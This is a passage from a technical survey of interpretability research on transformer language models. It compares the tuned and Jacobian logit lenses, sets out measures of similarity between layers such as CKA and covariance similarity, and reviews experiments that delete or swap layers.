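The team then erased the same directions from the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. But even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the later layers seem to use somewhat more of the hidden state than the lens does.

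A rank correlation compares only the sizes of the effects, so it can be high even if erasing a direction makes "dog" more likely according to the lens but less likely in the final output. A second test, stimulus-response alignment, compares the changes themselves. The team took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen text, one token at a time. The change in the lens's distribution is the stimulus, and the change in the model's final distribution is the response. A version of cosine similarity for probability distributions then measures how similar the two changes are.

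In Pythia 160M, the alignment rose with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the plain one. We should expect this rise, because a change made at a later layer passes through fewer layers that could transform it. But it also means that the lens predicts the effect of a change on the output less well in early layers.

### How the Jacobian lens differs

The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the output. If we add a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$, the final hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$ changes by approximately $\delta$ multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. There is a different Jacobian for every pair of positions in every text. Gurnee and colleagues average them:

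$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity gives the plain logit lens. Averaging over contexts is meant to remove what is specific to how one text uses a concept, leaving a list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but ten passages were enough to outperform the other two lenses at finding intermediate results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team usually measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

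A small example shows why this can differ from a trained map. Suppose the strength $x$ of "Mars" in a middle layer is always 0 or 1. The later layers pass $x$ on unchanged as the final score for "Mars", and they add 3 to the score for "red" whenever $x$ is above one half. When $x = 1$, the final scores are 1 for "Mars" and 3 for "red", so the model gives "red" a probability of 88 percent. A translator can reproduce this by scoring "red" as $3x$. The tuned lens would give "red" 88 percent at a layer where the model has computed only "Mars".

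The derivative gives a different answer. Changing $x$ slightly from 0 or 1 changes the score for "Mars" by the same amount, but it doesn't cross the threshold, so the score for "red" stays the same. The Jacobian lens therefore assigns "Mars" a score of 1 and "red" a score of 0, so "Mars" gets a probability of 73 percent. Neel Nanda explains the difference in much the same way in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the later computation, whereas a fitted map learns to predict its results.

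The real lenses behaved like this on the Mars prompt. From 38 percent of the depth onward, the tuned lens gave "red", while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". Gurnee's team thinks that the tuned lens detects what kind of word the answer will be and gives the most likely word of that kind. "Red" is a fairly safe guess for any question about a color, so its early appearance doesn't show that the model had already computed the answer.

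The team also built six sets of prompts whose intermediate results they knew in advance. The Jacobian lens found these results more reliably than the other two lenses in all six sets. The tuned lens came last overall, and it found almost nothing in the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next word at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence from the final output than even the plain lens through most of the network. A researcher who measured refinement only with the Jacobian lens would see little convergence until near the end, while the tuned lens shows it early in the same model.

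Interventions suggest that the model uses the intermediate results the lens shows. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the team exchanged the hidden state's components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed two steps, such exchanges gave the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate result took effect about 17 percent earlier than exchanging the answer. If the exchange worked only because the direction for "spider" contained part of the direction for "8", both should take effect at the same depth.

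### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by percentage of depth. The Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly noise up to about 38 percent. From there to about 92 percent, they often contain concepts that are neither the input nor the next word. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word being copied. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this switch as a limit of the method, since the readouts there show nothing that the output doesn't.

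Several statistics change at about the same depths. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and jumps at the end. Nearby positions often share a top word in the middle band, but rarely before or after it. The relative arrangement of the lens's directions is also similar within each band and different between bands. The boundaries are probably less sharp than they look, because the team sampled only some of the layers, and in other models the transitions were more gradual.

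It is unclear whether the early layers lack such concepts or whether the lens fails to read them. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, favour the second explanation. They estimated two sources of lens error in Qwen3-8B. One is that a linear map can't reproduce the nonlinear function that the remaining layers compute. The other is that an average of derivatives is generally not the best linear map. Both errors were largest for early layers and shrank towards the output.

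An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that the model itself also changes at around 38 percent. Gurnee's team replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the proportions and measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed names. In the early layers, its position followed the proportions smoothly, so a 30 percent mixture lay roughly 30 percent of the way along. From layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one end or the other and jumped between them at a threshold proportion.

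This result supports the boundary, but the early layers still carry information, since their hidden states clearly distinguish between the two countries. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of gradual refinement, because the model goes from a proportional mixture to a near-complete choice within a limited range of layers, and later layers don't make the choice much sharper.

### Criticism and attempts at replication

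Researchers disagree about what an average of Jacobians measures. Yan and colleagues prove that it equals the best linear fit to the final states if the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In the Mars example, a Gaussian $x$ would sometimes fall close to the threshold of one half, where a slight change has a large effect on "red". Those few steep slopes would raise the average to the slope of the fitted line, and the Jacobian lens would also predict "red". The difference between the two lenses in that example therefore depends on $x$ staying away from the threshold.

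Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument because real hidden states have extreme outliers. They also show in four open models that the average Jacobian can be quite unlike the individual Jacobians it averages. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient computation so that the Jacobian for a single input reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly. That Jacobian has to be recomputed for each new input, while $J_l$ is fixed but may fit no particular input well.

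Ostrow's team also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final states, $\rho_\tau$ is the share that survives averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that survives averaging over contexts. If a direction pushes the final state by one unit in half of all contexts and by one unit the opposite way in the other half, then $a$ is 1 but $\rho_c$ is 0. The lens therefore never responds to this direction, even though it affects the final state in every context. The team confirmed that the lens ranks directions this way in two-layer transformers trained on artificial data, but they did not test the theory on a large model.

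The lens favours directions whose effects stay steady across positions, so it isn't surprising that the concepts it finds in the middle band tend to persist from one position to the next. Ostrow and colleagues use the same point to explain why the lens shows a concept that the model has to concentrate on while it copies unrelated text. This selection can't fully explain the bands, because the method is the same at every layer but the persistence appears only in some.

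Nanda's group reproduced several of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 passages. Anthropic published this replication in a collection of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). In some of Nanda's prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate result, so the results were less clear-cut than in Claude. Nanda also noticed that in Anthropic's comparisons, a version of the lens that includes only effects on the current position did only slightly better than the plain logit lens. Much of the measured advantage may therefore come from including later positions, and less from correcting the coordinates. According to Gurnee's team, the restricted version still gives better readouts than the plain lens in the earlier layers.

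The blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens results on GPT-2. At all 11 layers tested in the 12-layer version, the plain lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. The next-token result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the plain lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it shows what the model is likely to say later. The post didn't test whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate results.

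### What the curves imply for gradual refinement

Even a good lens can miss information the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage with lines of about equal length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its lines at about the right width, so it must have kept track of their length, but the Jacobian lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. The concepts the lens picks out also account for no more than 10 percent of the variance of the hidden states.

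A word in the lens also doesn't have to affect the output. In another test, the lens showed "Spanish" while the model processed a Spanish passage, whatever the task was. When the model was asked to name an author who wrote in that language, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still continued in fluent Spanish after the exchange.

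The main evidence from lenses for gradual refinement is the steady fall in the tuned lens's perplexity. Some of that steadiness would appear whatever the layers were doing. If a linear map $M$ recovers $h_l$ from $h_{l+1}$, then the translator for layer $l+1$ can use the matrix $A_l M$, where $A_l$ is the matrix of layer $l$'s translator, and do at least as well as that translator. Each layer adds only a small update to the residual stream, so such a map should usually exist, at least approximately. The perplexity should therefore rarely rise with depth, even across layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. The size of each fall is more informative, because it measures how much easier the model's output has become to predict with a linear decoder.

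A fall in perplexity still doesn't show what kind of computation the layer did. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42 after about another eight percent of the model's depth, and 49 only in the final layers. The 21 is an intermediate result, like "Mars" on the way to "red", but computing it could make 49 easier for a translator to predict and so lower the perplexity.

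Averaging can also hide sudden changes. Suppose that each prediction in a 40-layer model jumps from wrong to right at a single layer, and that these jumps are spread evenly across the layers. Average accuracy then rises by 2.5 percentage points per layer, although no individual prediction improves gradually. Belrose's perplexity curves average over 16.4 million tokens, so ruling out such jumps would require looking at individual predictions.

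The hypothesis may fit ordinary text better than problems that take several steps. Gurnee's team erased the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at each position over a range of middle layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the next-word prediction changed far less at most positions in ordinary text. Perplexity curves are averaged mostly over ordinary text, where the model apparently doesn't need to compute a chain of intermediate results.

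## Measuring how similarity falls with layer separation

Lenses turn hidden states into words, so they show only the part of a state that is relevant to the output. Comparing the hidden states of two layers directly avoids this limit and lets us plot similarity against layer separation. In most models, similarity falls as the separation grows. It is hard to tell how much of this pattern is learned, because any network that adds a small vector to a long one at each layer will have similar hidden states in neighbouring layers.

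### What each measure leaves out

Cosine similarity compares a token's hidden states at two layers, and researchers usually average it over many tokens. It depends only on the directions of the two states, so lengthening one doesn't change the score. A constant vector shared by all hidden states inflates the score, and if that vector is large, even the states of unrelated words will have a high cosine similarity. One remedy is to subtract each layer's average state before comparing, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does.

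A layer's covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies over a set of tokens, and which dimensions vary together. Belrose and colleagues compare the covariance matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers by taking the cosine of their entries:

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of $A$'s squared entries. This measure describes the cloud of states as a whole and doesn't depend on which token has which state.

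Centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares the relationships between inputs. Let $H_i$ be a matrix with one row for each input, containing its state at layer $i$ minus the layer's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{\|H_j^\top H_i\|_F^2}{\|H_i^\top H_i\|_F\;\|H_j^\top H_j\|_F}.$$

CKA is equivalent to listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs at each of two layers and taking the cosine of the two lists. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling a whole layer doesn't change it.

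Suppose a layer's states are two-dimensional and centred on zero, with a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the next layer rotates every state by 90 degrees. The cosine between each token's states in the two layers is 0, the covariance similarity is 8/17, or 0.47, and CKA is 1. If the next layer instead randomly shuffled the states among tokens, the covariance similarity would be 1, while the average cosine and CKA would be close to 0.

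CKA ignores rotation, so it can mislead. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) used CKA to compare each layer with the last in a nine-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The similarity matched the accuracy of each layer's predictions only when the network had residual connections, because their additive updates keep the coordinates from rotating freely.

Belrose's team also tested whether the translator that the tuned lens learns for one layer works on another. The transfer penalty from layer $l$ to layer $l'$ is the increase in cross-entropy loss from using the translator on the wrong layer:

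$$T(l \to l') = \text{loss}(\text{translator}_l \text{ on } h_{l'}) - \text{loss}(\text{translator}_l \text{ on } h_l).$$

This measure depends only on differences that affect the decoded prediction. It also mixes two of the quantities that need to be kept apart, because a later layer may give a low loss either because its coordinates are similar or because its state is closer to the final prediction.

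### Drift in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance similarity of every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. At first, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the results. To see how two dimensions can do this, suppose one layer has variance 1 in each of 5,000 dimensions, and another is the same except that two dimensions have variance 1,000. Their covariance similarity is only 0.07, although their variances match in the other 4,998 dimensions. A third layer with variance 1,000 in those same two dimensions and none elsewhere would have a similarity of 0.999 to the second.

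Similarity between two layers declined smoothly with the number of layers separating them once the two outlier dimensions were removed. This is the clearest measurement of representational drift, the gradual change in how a model encodes the same content. The drift is uneven, since the covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of earlier layers.

Transfer penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers. Their rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78, so translators transferred worse between layers whose covariances differed more. This is consistent with drift making the translators fail, but layer separation affects both measures, which would correlate them even if neither influenced the other.

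Moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them also produced a larger penalty than the reverse. The layers without outliers are also the earliest, where the prediction is least developed, so both differences may contribute to the extra loss. Because a distance must be the same in both directions, the transfer penalty is not a distance.

### Blocks in Llama 2 and newer models

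Similarity in Llama 2 looks less like a steady decline. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) computed the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of all pairs of layers in the 7B and 13B models, which have 32 and 40 layers. Both models have a large middle block of layers that are all similar to each other. The hidden state four layers from the bottom is very similar to the one four layers from the top. The first and last few layers differ from the middle block. In the 13B model, the team distinguishes layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle block and the last one or two layers.

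Crossing one of these boundaries can therefore change the cosine more than crossing most of the middle block. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, but they treat a high cosine as only suggestive evidence of this. They rely more on its agreement with the results of skipping and reordering layers.

Newer models differ in how quickly similarity falls. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) computed CKA for all pairs of layers in 13 models and counted the pairs that scored at least 0.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs (96 percent) reach this threshold, compared with 36 percent of the non-adjacent pairs. The non-adjacent share is 93 percent in SmolLM3-3B, 81 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 19 percent in Qwen3-4B. Usama and Jung emphasise that non-adjacent pairs above the threshold outnumber adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times, but the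 shares are more informative because a model with 28 layers has 351 non-adjacent pairs and only 27 adjacent ones.

Layer separation also predicts similarity imperfectly within a single model. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 and layers 19 to 27 form one group of similar layers, with a different group between them, so similarity falls and then rises again as separation grows. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a rank correlation between CKA and layer separation of −0.89 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.82 in OLMo-2-7B, but only −0.48 in Pythia 410M.

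The same general pattern appears in LLaDA-8B, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the model's nearby layers are more similar than its distant ones by both cosine and CKA.

### How similar layers would be without refinement

Some researchers take high similarity between neighbouring layers as a sign that a layer does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls late layers "idle" when their cosine similarity with the previous layer exceeds 95 percent. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) uses the similarity between a block's input and output to choose which layers to remove.

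To test this inference, consider a network in which every layer adds something entirely new. Each update is perpendicular to everything already in the stream and 0.3 times as long as the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, each layer multiplies the squared length of the stream by $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$. The updates add nothing along the direction of $h_l$, so the dot product of $h_l$ with any later state remains $\|h_l\|^2$. The cosine is therefore the ratio of the two lengths:

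$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{\|h_l\|^2}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|} = \frac{\|h_l\|}{\|h_{l+n}\|} = 1.09^{-n/2}.$$

Neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.958, high enough that every layer would count as idle. Similarity decays exponentially, to 0.65 at a separation of 10 layers and 0.42 at 20. This decay doesn't show that layers lose information, because no layer has erased anything. If each update has its own dimensions, a linear map can recover $h_l$ exactly from any later state. High similarity between neighbours also doesn't show that layers refine a prediction.

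The numbers in this example are realistic. Gahtan and colleagues found that the average update was 0.29 to 0.37 times as long as the stream in three models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 times as long in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. At 0.18, perpendicular updates would give neighbouring layers a cosine of 0.98. *Deja Vu* (2023) measured the angles in Meta's OPT models and found that the cosine between a block's input and its update was close to 0, while the cosine between the input and the input plus the update was close to 1. The first layer was an exception because its update was relatively long.

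*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined several families of models and found that updates in the middle layers were nearly perpendicular to the stream. In later layers the updates were relatively smaller and pointed more along the stream, though in Phi-1 the trend in direction appeared to be reversed. An update along the stream lengthens it without turning it, so the late layers can be even more similar than in the example of perpendicular updates.

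The exponential form of the decay depends on the updates growing in proportion to the stream. If the updates instead all have the same length and the stream starts from zero, the stream's length after $i$ layers is proportional to $\sqrt{i}$, so the cosine between layers $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, is $\sqrt{i/j}$. Gahtan's team proves that CKA is $i/j$ if the updates also have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with one another. Layers 10 and 20 then have a CKA of 0.5, while layers 30 and 40, also ten layers apart, have a CKA of 0.75.

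### Comparing the updates instead of the states

One control is to remove the similarity that comes from the residual connection. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map can predict one layer's states from those of the layer before, scored as the share of the variance that the best such map reproduces. The score was about 0.99 in the models they tested, but it fell considerably when they subtracted the earlier state and predicted only the update.

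The high score is weak evidence of what a layer computes. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream and a linear map can't predict any of it, the map can still predict the rest of the state, so it scores 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

The same team also trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine between neighbouring layers towards 1. The average score of a 650-million-parameter model on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and its layers became less linear. If high similarity meant that layers contributed little, the penalty would be expected to lower the score. The team suggests that the model compensated for the greater similarity with more nonlinear processing, but did not test this explanation.

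The similarity between updates depends on the measure. Gahtan and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85 between neighbouring updates in six models, while Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated in direction. These results are compatible because two layers can respond to the same differences between texts but write their responses in perpendicular directions, in which case their updates have a CKA of 1 and a cosine of 0.

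The direction of the updates is more relevant to whether layers repeat one operation. In *Loop-$\mu$P*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared an untrained model with 64 separate stacks of 12 layers to one that runs a single stack 64 times. The separate stacks made nearly perpendicular updates, while the repeated stack's updates were all positively correlated. This correlation makes the stream's length grow in proportion to the number of repetitions instead of its square root. If an ordinary transformer's layers repeated the same step, their updates should be similarly aligned.

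Hidden states can also stay similar across layers while individual features appear and disappear quickly. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* trained one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into a small number of active features, on all layers of a model at once. As expected, neighbouring layers had more similar states in larger models. Yet for a given prompt, many features were active at only one layer. A measure that compares whole states can miss such changes when they are small relative to a large, stable residual stream.

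### Comparing with untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture but hasn't learned to predict anything, so the similarity between its layers gives another baseline. Gahtan and colleagues summarise each model by its "effective depth", which is 1 divided by the average CKA over all ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. Converting effective depth back to average CKA makes the comparison easier to read. For a 32-layer network with equal, uncorrelated updates, the average CKA is 0.52.

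| Model (32 layers) | Trained | Trained, tokens rescaled | Untrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Untrained models have highly similar layers too, so similarity alone is not evidence of a learned process. Training raised similarity considerably in Qwen3.5-4B and barely changed it in OLMo-2-7B. Training seems to have lowered it in Llama, but most of the difference comes from the first token, whose state at layer 2 is up to 310 times as long as usual. Gahtan's team averages the states over each passage before computing CKA, so this token can dominate the average. The second column of the table shows the result after they rescaled every token's state to the same length.

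The same problem could affect other CKA results, including those of Usama and Jung, who also average over each passage without rescaling the tokens. If very long states appear early in Qwen2.5-7B and disappear near the end, they could make the early and late layers look similar to each other and different from the middle layers. Nobody has tested this explanation for that model.

Untrained layers are more similar than the baseline of 0.52, even though their updates are nearly perpendicular, probably because CKA is insensitive to direction. A random matrix sends vectors in new directions but roughly preserves the distances between them, so different untrained layers add updates to the stream that arrange the texts in much the same way. The baseline assumes that the updates arrange the texts in unrelated ways, as well as being perpendicular.

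Gahtan and colleagues tested why layers in trained models are so similar. They first replaced the assumption that all updates are the same size with the sizes they had measured, but still treated the updates as uncorrelated. In all 16 models, the layers were still more similar than this calculation predicted. When they included the measured similarity between updates, the predicted layer similarity was too high for every model. Correlated updates can therefore explain the excess, but the calculation leaves out something that makes real layers less similar.

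CKA also has a small upward bias. With 10,000 samples of unrelated random states in 1,024 dimensions, Gahtan's team got an average CKA of 0.09 between neighbouring layers instead of 0. The bias is too small to explain values near 0.9, but it matters for distant layers with low scores.

The team also changed the residual connection in a 12-layer model that predicts individual letters of Shakespeare. Before adding each update, they multiplied the stream by a factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the ordinary design, the average CKA between neighbouring layers was 0.96. It fell to 0.95 with $\gamma = 0.75$, 0.84 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.52 with $\gamma = 0.25$. The residual connection is therefore a cause of the similarity. But at the two lowest settings the model learned only how common each letter is, so the experiment doesn't show what a working language model with dissimilar layers would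 look like.

### Turning similarity into a distance

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, require a distance between representations to have four properties, which a similarity score doesn't necessarily have. The distance must be zero only between equivalent representations, be the same in both directions, obey the triangle inequality, and equal the length of the shortest path between the two points. The last condition excludes measures such as one that gives every pair of different layers a distance of 1, which meets the other three conditions but doesn't separate near layers from far ones.

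Angular CKA, the angle whose cosine is CKA, meets all four. It treats each layer as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the point's coordinates are the dot products between the layer's representations of the inputs. A network is then a path over this sphere, with one step for each layer. The team's 2023 version, *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, develops this framework and uses it to relate networks' depth and width to their paths.

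Equal steps in layer number can correspond to different angles on the sphere. In the example with equal, uncorrelated updates, CKA is 1/2 between layers 1 and 2, an angle of 60 degrees, and 31/32 between layers 31 and 32, an angle of 14 degrees. The angle shrinks because updates of the same length are added to a longer stream. Distance can also be measured by the negative logarithm of the ratio $i/j$, which is $\ln j - \ln i$. This distance adds up along the stack, and going from layer 10 to layer 20 is as far as going from 20 to 40. In the example where updates grow with the stream, the negative logarithm of the cosine is proportional to layer separation. So even in these simple networks, whether layer separation works as a distance depends on how update sizes change with depth.

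Lange and colleagues applied angular CKA to image classifiers. When they plotted residual networks of different depths against relative depth, the paths nearly coincided, so each layer covers less distance in a deeper network. Ten layers would therefore span a greater distance in a 20-layer network than in a 100-layer one.

They also expected training to straighten the path from the image to its label, but successive steps met at close to 90 degrees, and training brought the angles closer to 90. For every 0.1 radians that a block moved towards the target, it moved about 0.3 radians sideways. The team found the right angles surprising, but they are exactly what uncorrelated, equal updates produce. The CKA values in that example multiply along the path (10/20 × 20/40 = 10/40), and on a sphere this makes each step perpendicular to the one before. The result is evidence against the idea that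 all layers move steadily in one direction, at least in these networks and by this measure.

In the 32-layer example, the direct angle between the first and last layers is 88 degrees, while the 31 steps along the crooked path between them add up to 734 degrees. The direct angle can't exceed 90 degrees because CKA is never negative, but the path gets longer with every layer. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the ordinary straight-line distance between hidden states, and divides the path's length by the distance between its ends. A straight path has a ratio of 1, and 31 perpendicular steps of equal length have a ratio of $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6. Unlike angular CKA, this ratio also depends on the lengths of the hidden-state vectors.

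None of these distances takes account of what the model predicts. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to measure distances between hidden states with the Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on how easily one could tell their token distributions apart. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos \sum_v \sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}.$$

Unlike KL divergence, the Fisher–Rao distance is a proper distance. In the tea and coffee example, the KL divergences of the two steps through the middle layer added up to less than half the direct divergence. The Fisher–Rao distances are 0.44 from the early layer to the middle one and 0.93 from there to the final one, which add up to the direct distance of 1.37. The distance can show progress towards the output without the distortions of KL divergence, but it is zero between two very different hidden states that give the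 same prediction. The proposal also measures how much each layer distorts these distances as it transforms the states.

Lange's team instead wanted a distance that reflects how hard it is to compute one representation from another. They doubt that angular CKA does this and expect that a measure that did would be asymmetric. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, even though the product determines them completely. Likewise, a later layer could be easy to compute from an earlier one, but the earlier one hard to recover from it.

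## Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours

To measure how much the rest of a network depends on what a layer adds, researchers alter the trained model and see how its output changes. The similarity of two hidden states doesn't show this causal influence. The simplest alterations are to delete one layer or to swap two neighbours. Most transformers still work fairly well after either change to their middle layers, but not after either change to the first layer.

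### What the two interventions change

Layer deletion skips layer $l$, so that the next layer receives $h_l$ where it would normally receive $h_l + F_l(h_l)$. A layer swap runs layer $l+1$ before layer $l$:

$$h' = h_l + F_{l+1}(h_l), \qquad h_{l+2}^{\text{swap}} = h' + F_l(h').$$

When two neighbouring layers are swapped, each still runs once but receives a kind of input it never received in training. The model is not retrained after a swap or a deletion.

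Deleting one layer changes more than that layer's term in the final state, even though the residual stream is additive. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. If we delete layer 5 of a 32-layer model, every layer above it receives a different input and responds to the difference nonlinearly, so all the later terms in the sum change too. Additivity therefore doesn't guarantee that deleting or swapping layers is safe, and we need experiments to find out how much the later terms change.

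### Residual image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from image classifiers. They trained a 110-layer residual network, made of 54 blocks, and a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. A 200-layer residual network trained on a larger set of images gave similar results.

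The team explained this by expanding the update equation. For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ with input $y_0$,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

A signal can go through each block of a residual network or skip it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block breaks only half of them. VGG has a single path, which breaks if any layer is deleted. Veit and colleagues compared the residual network to an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are averaged, because its error, like an ensemble's, rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more randomly chosen pairs.

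They also argued that the paths that matter for training are short. Over 95 percent of the paths in the 54-block network go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the training gradient that reaches the input along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it. Paths of more than about 20 blocks contribute almost no gradient.

Counting paths can't be the whole explanation, though. The paths are not separate terms in a sum, because $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ splits into one term per path only if $f_2$ is linear. Deleting any one block removes the same number of paths, but the damage depends on which block is deleted. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves fewer than one path in a thousand, yet the network's error was only about 20 percent. How much each block contributes must matter more than how many paths go through it.

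### The same experiments on language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They skipped each of the 32 layers in turn and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

Perplexity is an average, however, so many individual predictions can change without moving it much. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) measured how often the top-ranked token changed when a single layer other than the first or last was deleted. At the end of training, deleting one layer changed an average of 13 percent of top predictions in OLMo-2 7B, 27 percent in OLMo-2 1B and 37 percent in Pythia 160M. These models have 32, 16 and 12 layers, so a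 single layer seems to matter less in a deeper model, although the models also differ in size and training data.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study. It covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the four GPT-2 models and four of the Pythia models, the team deleted each layer and swapped each adjacent pair, one change at a time. They ran each altered model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the loss, the KL divergence from the intact model's output, how often the top prediction stayed the same, and the entropy of the predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They also ran three standard benchmarks, which showed a similar pattern.

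With one layer deleted or two neighbouring layers swapped, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions in every model. Their entropy became very high, which means the models spread probability over many tokens instead of repeating one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

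In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. For example, the order 1-2-4-3-5 was compared with 1-2-4-5. Lad and colleagues think this suggests that some of the operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but say that this needs further experiments. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) likewise reports that swapping single layers barely affected performance except near the input. It tested other models, including some that gained layers during training.

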